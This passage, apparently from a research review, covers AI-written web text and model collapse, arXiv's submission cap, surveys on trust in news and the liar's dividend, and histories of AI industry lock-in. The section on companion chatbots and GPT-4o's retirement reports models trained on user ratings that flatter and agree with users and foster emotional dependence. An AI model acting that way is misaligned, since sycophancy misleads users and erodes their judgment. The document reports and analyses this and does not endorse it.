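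Leading models have improved greatly since 2022, even as AI text spread across the web, so any harm it has done to their training has not stopped progress. That doesn't rule out harm, because developers choose their data carefully and outsiders can't see how the same models would have performed if trained on a web with less AI text.

### A loop between data and adoption

The simulations leave out how people respond when AI gets worse. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) includes this response in an economic model where businesses choose between human workers and AI. The AI is productive because it learns from the record of everything businesses have done, but its output mostly repeats that record. Human workers see less of the record and contribute more that is new.

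In the paper's main example, data from AI carry only 8% as much new information as data from people. A fall in the price of AI pushes adoption to 100%. The shared data then deteriorate, AI becomes less productive, and businesses return some of the work to people. Adoption settles at about 70%.

Businesses in a competitive market ignore the damage their AI use does to everyone's data, so a tax on AI use would help. A monopoly AI seller would care about future data, but would charge so much that businesses used too little AI. In that case, the best policy would be a subsidy.

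The 8% figure is the weakest part of the argument. It comes from experiments on repeated training, including work by Alemohammad and colleagues. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, almost all the experiments in that work drew a fixed amount of data from the latest model and didn't accumulate it. If developers keep old data and select new data well, the true figure could be much higher and the rebound in human work much smaller. The 70% forecast is best read as an illustration.

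### How much of the web is AI text

The best measurement so far is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use to train AI models. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

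The figure was 29.5% for .com sites, but about 6% for .gov and .edu sites. It was 27.5% among the sites with the fewest important incoming links and 11.6% among the most central ones, such as the Internet Archive. Readers who stick to well-known sites probably see less AI text than the average suggests.

Getting from a detector's output to such figures takes a correction for two errors. A detector flags some human text (false positives) and misses some AI text. Its *sensitivity* is the share of AI text it catches. The simplest correction is

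true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Visokay and colleagues measured false positives by running their main detector on pages from before 2022, when the web had hardly any AI text. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages, perhaps because it reacted to site templates. It detected about 72% of the English test texts written by AI.

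If this detector flags 30% of a set of English pages, the true share is (0.30 − 0.045) ÷ (0.72 − 0.045), or about 38%. If it flags 30% of a set of bilingual pages, the true share is about 3%. A study that reports only the share flagged may therefore be badly wrong in either direction.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17% of pages with no English contain AI text, compared with 33% of English pages. The 17% figure assumes that the detector catches 36% of AI text on pages with no English, as it did in tests. But the test texts came from models of about 2023, and over half of the sampled pages with no English were in languages that no test set covered. If the detector catches half of today's AI text on these pages, the figure would be closer to 12%.

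The narrow interval around 24% therefore leaves out uncertainty about the statistical model itself. Once AI text became common, nobody had a labelled sample of the web to check the detector against. A rise in AI text and a change in the detector's sensitivity look alike in the data, so the researchers had to assume that the sensitivity changed fairly little. They also identify errors that would make their estimate too low, such as their two detectors tending to miss the same AI texts.

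Other studies cover narrower kinds of text. Visokay and colleagues summarise several of them, and *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites the Wikipedia figure.

| Text | Estimated share involving AI | Treatment of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Newly archived English web pages, mid-2025 | About 35% | No correction |
| English online articles, early 2026 | Nearly half | Correction for false positives only |
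| US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | About 9% | Some correction |
| New English Wikipedia articles, 2024 | Over 5% | Detector set to flag about 1% of older articles |
| Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | About 22% | Comparison of word frequencies, with no verdict on single papers |

New pages contain a larger share of AI text than the web as a whole because the web still holds many pages from before 2022. The Wikipedia estimate is old and is close to the detector's limits. With 1% false positives, a flagged share of 5% implies a true share of about 4% if the detector catches all AI text and almost 6% if it misses 28% of it.

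Liang and colleagues based their estimate for scientific abstracts on words that suddenly became more common across whole fields. This avoids the errors of a detector that judges one document at a time. But scientists may pick up words that chatbots use often from reading and use them in their own writing, which would inflate the estimate.

None of these studies measures accuracy. An AI-edited page may be clearer and more correct than the page it replaced, so a share of 24% doesn't mean that a quarter of the web has become worse. Whether people believe what they read is a separate question.

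### arXiv's limit on submissions

Scientists have better evidence of strain on arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteers screen submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

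From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Rejected papers count toward the limit because moderators still have to spend time on them, as 闻乐 (2026) explained on the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The problems arXiv named included "salami papers", which split one piece of research into several submissions.

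Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month's figures can't show that the limit failed, since the total might have been even higher without it. But the limit only restrains people who would submit more than two papers, and it applies to the submitter, not to every author. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different members submit.

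AI probably explains much of the growth. Submissions in arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while those in the other categories roughly doubled. Some of that increase comes from more people studying AI, and Boboris acknowledges that AI tools make parts of real research faster. The number of submissions indicates the load on moderators but is weak evidence of how many papers are bad.

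Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, use the term "epistemic flood" for what happens when plausible content is far easier to produce than to check. If moderators spent ten minutes on each of October's submissions, they would need about 7,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 40 people for a month, while authors can add submissions in minutes.

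arXiv has tried other rules too. It now requires computer science review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first, as The Decoder reported. Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, but only on "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations of papers that don't exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) support the penalty but doubt that anyone can enforce it at scale.

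These measures hinder honest researchers, who may have to wait a month to post a third paper. But the measures are reversible, since arXiv can raise the limit whenever its moderators can cope. Bad papers that get through are harder to remove, because a paper becomes part of the permanent scholarly record once arXiv announces it.

### Archives, labels and filters

Web pages from 2021 still exist in public archives such as Common Crawl, where any developer can retrieve them. To check that pages from before 2022 were free of AI text, Visokay and colleagues ran a second, commercial detector on 20,100 of them, and it flagged only two. Model collapse therefore can't destroy the original data, though they could be lost if people stop preserving them.

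An archive of old crawls contains nothing about later developments, such as a medicine approved in 2025. The economic model likewise assumes that old data lose value as the world changes. Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers need a continuing supply of text from people as well as these crawls. They expect records of people's real interactions with language models to become more valuable, which would favour companies that already have many users.

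Labels showing where a text came from could keep future human writing separate from AI text. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that developers share the information needed to trace AI text, but say it is unclear how anyone could trace it at scale. A company that hosts its model could record the model's output, but it has no such record when an open-weight model runs on other people's computers. Even a perfect labeling system would not label text published before it was introduced.

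Developers have to rely on filters for that text. The table shows what would happen if they deleted every page flagged by Visokay and colleagues' main detector, given the detector's measured error rates. For pages without English, the table uses the 1% false positive rate that the researchers targeted when they set the detector's threshold.

| Pages | AI share before filtering | AI share after filtering | Human pages deleted by mistake |
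|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| English and another language | 20.2% | 9.0% | 28.5% |
| No English | 17.0% | 11.6% | 1% |

Filtering helps most in English, and for bilingual pages it would discard more than a quarter of the human writing. The commercial detector does much better, catching 71% of the AI test texts in other languages, but its maker charges by the word, and Visokay and colleagues could not afford to run it on their whole sample. A rich developer could, so part of the problem is an ongoing cost that burdens smaller developers most.

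The results on accumulation suggest that developers can tolerate some AI text in their training data if enough good original data remain. Filtering for quality may be more useful than filtering by authorship.

### Lost authorship and lost contributors

Nobody can fully separate human from AI text published since 2022. Researchers can estimate what share of a million pages involved AI, but a detector gives only weak evidence about any single page. In October 2026, the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put their winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Visokay and colleagues mention the case as a warning against treating detector scores as proof. Unless someone kept drafts or chatbot logs, it may never be certain who wrote a text.

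This loss of information about the text is permanent, and it matters a great deal to an accused author. It may matter much less for training models, because a developer can work with estimates and discard doubtful pages.

Filtering out AI text can't recover writing that people never published. *Generative AI and Data Quality* cites research by Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's introduction reduced contributions to Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. A programmer who asks a chatbot gets an answer faster, but the exchange stays in the provider's logs, where the next person with the same problem can't find it. The fall in posts probably overstates the loss of knowledge, because some of the missing questions would have been repetitive.

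Contributors could come back if chatbots became less useful or a site gave them a reason to return. But a site like this depends on experts who turn up because others do, and the longer they are away, the harder it is to bring them back together. Even if they return, they may have forgotten how they solved an obscure problem in 2024 that nobody asked about in public.

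## Surveys and experiments on public trust

Public trust can mean trust in news organisations, trust in photographs and recordings as evidence, or trust in the companies that make AI. One can rise while another falls, but people who warn that AI is destroying public trust often don't distinguish between them. A voter who has seen many fake videos might stop believing videos from strangers, rely more on a newspaper that checks its pictures, and think worse of the company whose software made the fakes.

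### Trust in the news

The polling company Gallup first asked Americans in 1972 how much they trust the mass media to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low* counts people who answer "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

| Year | Share who trust the media |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 68% |
| Late 1990s and early 2000s | 51–55% |
| 2016 | 32% |
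| 2018 | 45% |
| 2020 | 40% |
| 2022 | 34% |
| 2024 | 31% |
| 2025 | 28% |
| 2026 | 33% |

Most of the fall in trust in the media came before generative AI was in wide use. Gallup's *Media Confidence in U.S. Matches 2016 Record Low* puts trust at 34% in 2022, 34 points below the 1972 level that Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Trust fell another six points by 2025 and regained five in 2026, leaving it one point lower than in 2022.

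Trust changed more within each party than it did overall. Democrats' trust fell from 70% in 2022 to 50% in 2026, while Republicans' trust rose from 8% to 22% in the last year alone (Fischer, 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*). AI fakes reach supporters of both parties, so they can't easily explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. Politics is a likelier cause. But the poll can't rule out that AI lowered everybody's trust a little while politics raised Republicans' trust by more. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a similar country that doesn't have generative AI, and no such country exists.

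Chance may also account for some of the latest rise. Gallup's 2025 poll had a sample of 1,000 and a margin of error of four points, according to Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low*. If the 2026 poll was similar, the margin of error for the difference between the two polls is nearly six points, which is more than the five-point rise. The 14-point jump among Republicans is probably too large to be due to chance.

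The wording of the question matters too. In June 2026, Gallup's separate poll on confidence in institutions found record lows for television news and newspapers, according to *Public Confidence in TV News and Newspapers at Record Lows, Gallup Finds* (Bannister, 2026), published by the conservative site NewsBusters. Three months later, the question about accurate reporting showed a rise.

The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford asks people in dozens of countries whether they think they can trust most news most of the time. In its 2026 report, fewer than four in ten said they could, according to *'Unsettled Time'*, a summary from the Global Investigative Journalism Network. The share was 38% in 2020, rose to 44% during the pandemic in 2021, and stood at 40% from 2023 to 2025. The 2026 figure may therefore be close to its level before generative AI. The institute has also added countries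 over the years, which can move the average slightly even if nobody changes their mind.

### Trust in AI companies

Surveys about AI companies don't go back nearly as far. Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust every year, reported in 2024 that trust in these companies had fallen over five years from 61% to 53% worldwide and from 50% to 35% in the United States. Some of that fall may predate ChatGPT.

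This fall in trust may not be a harm. It could protect people who relied too much on a chatbot's medical advice, but it does damage when it leads people to refuse something that works, such as a reliable tool for finding tumours.

### Trust in images

In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people judging whether images of everyday scenes were real or AI-generated correctly identified about 80% of the real images and 58% of the AI-generated ones. With more unusual scenes, they did as well on the real images but recognised only 40% of the AI-generated ones.

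Suppose one in ten of the everyday images a person sees is AI-generated. Out of 1,000 images, someone with these error rates would correctly reject 58 fakes and wrongly reject 180 real photographs, so about three-quarters of the rejected images would be real. People scrolling through a feed are probably less suspicious than people taking a test, but the example shows how most of the images people doubt can be real when fakes are a minority.

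Teaching people about AI can increase this doubt. *Echoes of Doubt* describes an experiment in which lessons about generative AI made people slightly more inclined to judge online news false, and warns that such lessons could undermine genuine news.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the advantage a guilty person gains by calling true evidence fake. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a recording as an AI fake, arguing that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) cites investigations showing that the recording was authentic. One person replied that Ardol wasn't important enough for anyone to fake his voice. The public trusted his claim less than it trusted an actual deepfake (a realistic AI-made imitation of a person) examined in the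 same study.

*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports that only one earlier series of studies had tested whether the tactic works. In that series, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. About 11,800 participants read about an offensive or embarrassing remark that one of four former politicians, two from each party, had really made, and about 3,500 saw the remark on video.

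In four of the experiments, some participants then read a statement, written by the researchers in the politician's name, falsely claiming that the story or video was fake. Others saw no response. One version of the statement stressed how much misinformation there is, and another blamed political opponents. The table shows how each version changed support for the politician, in *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

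| False claim | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| Stresses misinformation | Up 0.17 | No significant change in 2021 or 2022 |
| Blames opponents | Up 0.21 | No significant change in 2021; up 0.14 in 2022 |

The effects for text are fairly large for a single statement. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim.

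This is good evidence of a liar's dividend but weak evidence that AI created it, since politicians were calling written stories false long before deepfakes existed. In the remaining experiment, with 2,996 people, the claim of misinformation did better than an apology but not significantly better than a plain denial.

The false claims helped in only one of four tests with video, where deepfakes should matter most. The test in which they helped took place in November 2022. More people had heard of deepfakes by then than in 2021, but it was also just after an election, when partisan feeling was high. The experiments ended before realistic video generators were widely available, so the tactic may work better now.

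In early 2024, Grohmann and colleagues again tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real footage a deepfake, this time with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Participants watched genuine footage of an American politician slurring during a speech, with an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology.

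The comparison with an apology exaggerates the liar's dividend, because an apology accepts the evidence and may itself damage the politician. No participant saw the video without a response from the politician. In the study's own analysis, only about a sixth of the difference came from people being more likely to think the video was fake.

In these experiments, false claims did not significantly lower trust in the media compared with no response. The German study also found no significant drop compared with an apology. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno did find lower trust after a false claim than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the media got the story right. But each participant saw only one or two such claims. Hearing them from politicians every week for ten years could have a different effect, which an experiment lasting a few minutes cannot measure.

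A false claim can also be useful without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander on trial for war crimes who says that somebody cloned the voice on a recorded order. Even if the claim never persuades the judges, prosecutors may have to spend time and money proving that the recording is real.

### A newspaper's experiment

Doubt about images might help news outlets that check them. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two randomly assigned picture quizzes. In one, they saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. In the other, they had to say where real photographs had been taken.

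Readers answered 28% of the questions in the AI quiz correctly, slightly more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Afterward, they were more worried about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations.

Their trust in news outlets and social media platforms also fell slightly, by 0.1 standard deviations according to the 2025 summary and 0.05 according to a July presentation by Campante and colleagues (2026). Trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself was about 2.9 out of 3 and fell by 0.02.

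Yet the same readers' visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5% over the next three days compared with the other group's. After five months, about 1.1 percentage points more of them still subscribed, which meant their cancellation rate was roughly a third lower. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information. If fakes make every source less reliable but affect a careful newspaper least, that newspaper becomes more valuable compared with the alternatives, even though readers trust it a little less than before.

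The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the quiz changed what these readers did. It is much weaker evidence about the general public, because about 94% of the participants already subscribed and about half were 60 or older. Light readers did not visit more often, so the extra visits came from people who already read the newspaper a lot. The experiment can't show whether someone who gets all their news from TikTok would turn to a newspaper or give up on news.

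The effect on visits faded within about a week. In February 2026 a follow-up survey of 1,683 people found no sign that the single alarming quiz had a lasting effect on concern or trust. The researchers describe this as a different sample, and its members gave the newspaper almost perfect scores, so the survey may have missed people whose trust had fallen.

### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

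The 2026 US midterm elections were a natural place to look for the predicted effects. In September, Radcliffe and Burton noted in *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks* (2026) that AI-generated campaign ads were on the rise. By the end of the elections, political groups had spent $187 million promoting such ads, over 3,000 times the total of about $60,000 in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026).

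Spending doesn't measure deception, because some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage while others made deepfakes of their opponents. The rise in media trust that Gallup found doesn't show that the ads were harmless either, because interviewing ended on 17 September, almost seven weeks before the election. Comparing districts with many and few AI ads would help, but campaigns tend to advertise in close races, where voters may already be angrier. A better test would be to show the ads in randomly chosen areas and survey voters there months later.

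### How quickly trust recovers

Trust in the media rose 13 points in the two years after its 2016 low. Democrats' trust went from 51% in 2016 to at least 68% in every reading from 2017 to 2022. These rebounds suggest that people can regain lost trust. But total trust has never returned to the 68–72% of the 1970s, so trust can recover quickly from one bad year and still decline over decades.

Damage from a single fake can also fade. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some watched a deepfake of a politician making extreme statements. Most doubted the video but still thought worse of the politician. Fact-checks reduced belief in the video but did not repair the politician's reputation. Most of the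 damage was gone by the end of the week, but an election held before then would not be rerun, and a real campaign could keep producing new fakes.

A convincing recovery of trust in news would be a rise that lasts several years and includes supporters of both parties. For recordings, recovery would mean that people believe more of the genuine ones without believing more of the fakes, because believing all recordings again would be a mistake while fakes are common.

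Digital signatures could help people recognize genuine recordings. A camera can attach a code to each recording that a forger can't imitate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this removes the liar's dividend (the advantage liars gain from being able to dismiss genuine recordings as fake) for signed recordings but raises it for unsigned ones. Suppose 90 of every 100 damaging recordings are genuine. Without signatures, the chance that any one of them is fake is 10%. If cameras sign 72 of the genuine recordings, 18 genuine ones and 10 fakes remain unsigned, so the chance that an unsigned recording is fake rises to about 36%. A bystander who films a police beating on an old phone would then find it harder to convince people that the recording is genuine.

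## Histories of early industry practice

Signed recordings become more useful as more cameras produce them, because courts and newsrooms then have a reason to check signatures. Many technologies and business habits also become more useful as they spread, so an early choice can outlast the reasons for it. Whether this has happened in generative AI is mainly a question for historians, who can see what companies did but can't observe what would have happened if the companies had started differently.

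### Arthur's model of lock-in

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist Brian Arthur. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each user picks whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive and keeps it permanently. Each adoption makes that technology more valuable to later users. According to *Path Dependence*, railway gauges work this way, because a gauge is worth more to a railway if more connecting lines use it.

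Suppose people in the second group prefer B by 5 units, and A's relative value rises by 0.5 units for each adopter it has beyond B's total. If A leads by 4 adopters, it gains only 2 units, so they still choose B. Once the lead passes 10, A gains more than 5 units and they choose A too. Everybody now chooses A, so its lead can only grow.

Until lock-in, each new adopter moves the lead up or down by one at random. If A's supporters prefer A as strongly as B's supporters prefer B, either technology may win, and lock-in takes 121 adopters on average. If A's supporters prefer it by 10 units, they abandon it only when it is more than 20 adopters behind, and A wins about two times in three.

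Lock-in is expensive to undo. When technology A leads technology B by 100, A is worth 45 more than B even to someone who initially preferred B, so a subsidy for B would have to exceed 45. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, Arthur (1983) warns that a small subsidy to the losing technology has no effect, while a large one drives out the winner.

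The winner can also be the worse technology. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a return of 10 from A and 4 from B, so they choose A, and everyone after them does the same. But B improves faster with use, and would have been better for any group of more than 30 adopters.

### The case against lock-in

Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that bad lock-ins are much rarer than such examples suggest. Some early choices last but do no harm, because the alternative was no better. Others turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. They see a market failure only where people could have known about a better outcome and reached it, but did not.

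They think this requires unusual conditions, because anyone who sees that B is better can make money by buying the rights to it and paying early users to adopt it. With 100 expected adopters in Arthur's example, the owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on this, compared with 1,450 for the owner of A. Their main historical case is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines, which recorded for longer, arrived in the summer of 1977 and were outselling Betamax within months.

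This argument works well for products whose buyers live with the consequences, but it is weaker when the harm falls on someone else. A company doesn't profit from leaving a photographer's pictures out of an image generator's training data unless its customers care. Liebowitz and Margolis don't count a mistake as inefficient if nobody could have foreseen it, but people can still suffer from it. Early objections to a practice are useful evidence of whether the problem was foreseeable.

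### Training on web data without consent

Search engines collected web pages without asking permission, and AI developers inherited the habit. Since the 1990s, website owners have been able to use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away, and companies have usually treated its absence as permission. Owners tolerated this because search engines sent them readers. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages in 2019, and later models on far more, without asking the people who wrote the pages.

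Objections to training AI models on scraped data became loud only when the public could see what the models produced. Artists and the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in early 2023. OpenAI explained how to block its crawler that August, months after it had released GPT-4.

The practice has changed since then, though unevenly. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023, and many publishers have sold licences since. Some AI companies have also settled copyright suits. A 2024 audit led by Shayne Longpre found that owners had fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and over 28% of the text from its most important sources, mostly within a year.

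Licences mainly benefit owners who are big enough to negotiate. A blogger can block a crawler tomorrow, but that won't remove the copies developers downloaded in 2021. Owners must still object by default, and Arthur's mechanism helps explain why. Each company that trained on free web text made it harder for its rivals to abstain.

### GPT-2 and release by default

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it gave a few news outlets a demonstration but withheld the full model. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that critics, many of them academics, called the model's danger overblown or suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI released progressively larger versions, ending with the full model that November. Two graduate students had already released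 their own replica by then.

OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 in 2020. In November 2022, it opened ChatGPT to anyone who signed up. Competitors rushed out their own chatbots within months, and wide release became the normal way to launch a model.

Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release, rejects OpenAI's account that its caution rested on a belief in sudden AGI. He also feared that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting.

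Brundage knows the motives firsthand, but he is also defending his own work, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in making early caution look excessive. The lack of any GPT-2 disaster shows that the model was fairly harmless, but nobody could be sure of that in February 2019, so it doesn't settle whether the caution was excessive. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan he doubted that OpenAI's releases would be similar enough to each other for iterative deployment to work well.

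In 2026 some companies became more cautious again. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected cybersecurity defenders that April. OpenAI advises customers of a retiring cybersecurity model to switch to "the most capable cyber model available to you", which implies that customers have different levels of access. Companies that host their own models, at least, could therefore stop releasing them by default. But these restrictions respond to the obvious danger of models that are skilled at hacking, and a chatbot that flattered its users would probably not trigger them.

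### Safety reports written by the developer

In 2018 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a "model card" with each model, giving its intended uses and test results. OpenAI issued a much longer "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023. That July, seven leading companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models.

Nobody could enforce AI companies' promise to publish safety information about their new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card until about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments.

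A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, so they can no longer skip it when they are in a hurry. But the developer still writes the report and chooses most of the tests. Legislators made an existing practice compulsory, which was quicker than creating an agency to inspect models but may make such an agency seem less necessary.

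### Chatbots that please and keep company

Companion apps such as Replika were already several years old when ChatGPT appeared. General-purpose chatbots acquired some of the same appeal, partly because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to be agreed with. GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, could laugh at a joke and let users interrupt it. Altman marked the launch by posting "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese site QbitAI (量子位).

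Weeks before the launch, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google, warned in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that human-like assistants could create unhealthy dependence. There was also a precedent from 2023, when Replika's maker removed erotic role-play and many users grieved as if a companion had died, according to studies cited by Lai (2026) in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*.

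### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. OpenAI gave users no warning, as Willison (2025) pointed out at the time.

Users protested within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days and found that about 13% described relying on the model for work and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business. Another had a companion called Rui and believed that Rui could not exist on any other model.

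Altman relented the next day, promising to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and to watch how much they used it. By 12 August every paying user had it back. Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed the model again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

GPT-4o had only recently been restored when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in late September that the system could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had picked. People who had fought to keep GPT-4o felt they were losing it again in the conversations that mattered most to them.

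On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now had more of the warmth people had missed. Fifteen days is hard to describe as "plenty of notice". For every 100 million users, 0.1% is 100,000 people. The figure also understates the model's appeal, because free users could not select it and, according to one petition, ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5.

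This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision to retire GPT-4o. About thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes to a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters, and the largest petition had 23,930 signatures by October, 量子位 reports. Since August, users had had six months to move, the replacements had improved, and families had begun suing over deaths linked to GPT-4o. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each of these changes affected the decision.

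The first withdrawal therefore failed for commercial rather than technical reasons. OpenAI could have kept GPT-4o off ChatGPT in August if it had been willing to lose some customers. Arthur's model fits the episode poorly, because one person's use of GPT-4o brought little benefit to other users. Users found it hard to leave because of their own history with GPT-4o. Such attachment can be intense, but newcomers don't share it, so the number of people affected shrinks after a withdrawal.

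The practice of making chatbots warm has outlasted GPT-4o. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, but it used the protesters' feedback to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality, including a "Friendly" style. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that an OpenAI employee drew the opposite lesson from the protests. The employee saw them as evidence that GPT-4o was dangerous, because it had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement.

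Wu's larger study suggests that the protesters had mixed motives. Of 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. But an AI model, GPT-4o mini, classified the posts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users. Neither Wu's study nor Lai's can show how many people were attached to GPT-4o, or how they were doing a year later.

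Businesses kept access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. The last text versions are due to shut down there on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Some customers may be able to pay for continued access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that other users tried to build their own versions before the February retirement.

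In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI can withdraw the model now, but nobody could once the weights were published. Keeping the weights in storage carries much less risk. Anthropic pledged in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company exists. It also still lets paying users talk to Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January.

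### Dependence on AI

People can also come to depend on AI in general rather than on a particular model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, argue that heavy reliance erodes skills and leaves people and countries exposed if AI services fail or a foreign government cuts off access. They say this is already happening and want safety researchers to take it as seriously as model behaviour. They argue largely from scenarios, which are useful for planning but don't show how common the problem is.

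Some direct evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

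Experienced doctors could presumably recover such a skill with practice. It would be harder to restore in a profession whose younger members had never learned it, especially after the older ones retired.

### How the choice of cases can mislead

Historians tend to write about practices that lasted or caused trouble. Suppose AI companies had 20 common practices in 2022 and had dropped 15 of them by 2026. Someone who studied only the remaining five would find that every one had become entrenched, although the true rate was 25%. A history of lock-in could easily leave out ChatGPT's option to make shared chats searchable, because OpenAI removed it within days of the first reports. Web scraping, wide release, self-written safety reports and companionable chatbots all became famous through controversy, so they are poor evidence of how often early practices last.

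The choice of starting date also affects how the restrictions of 2026 look in a history of model releases. They look like a return to an old custom if the history begins with GPT-2, and like a reform if it begins with ChatGPT.

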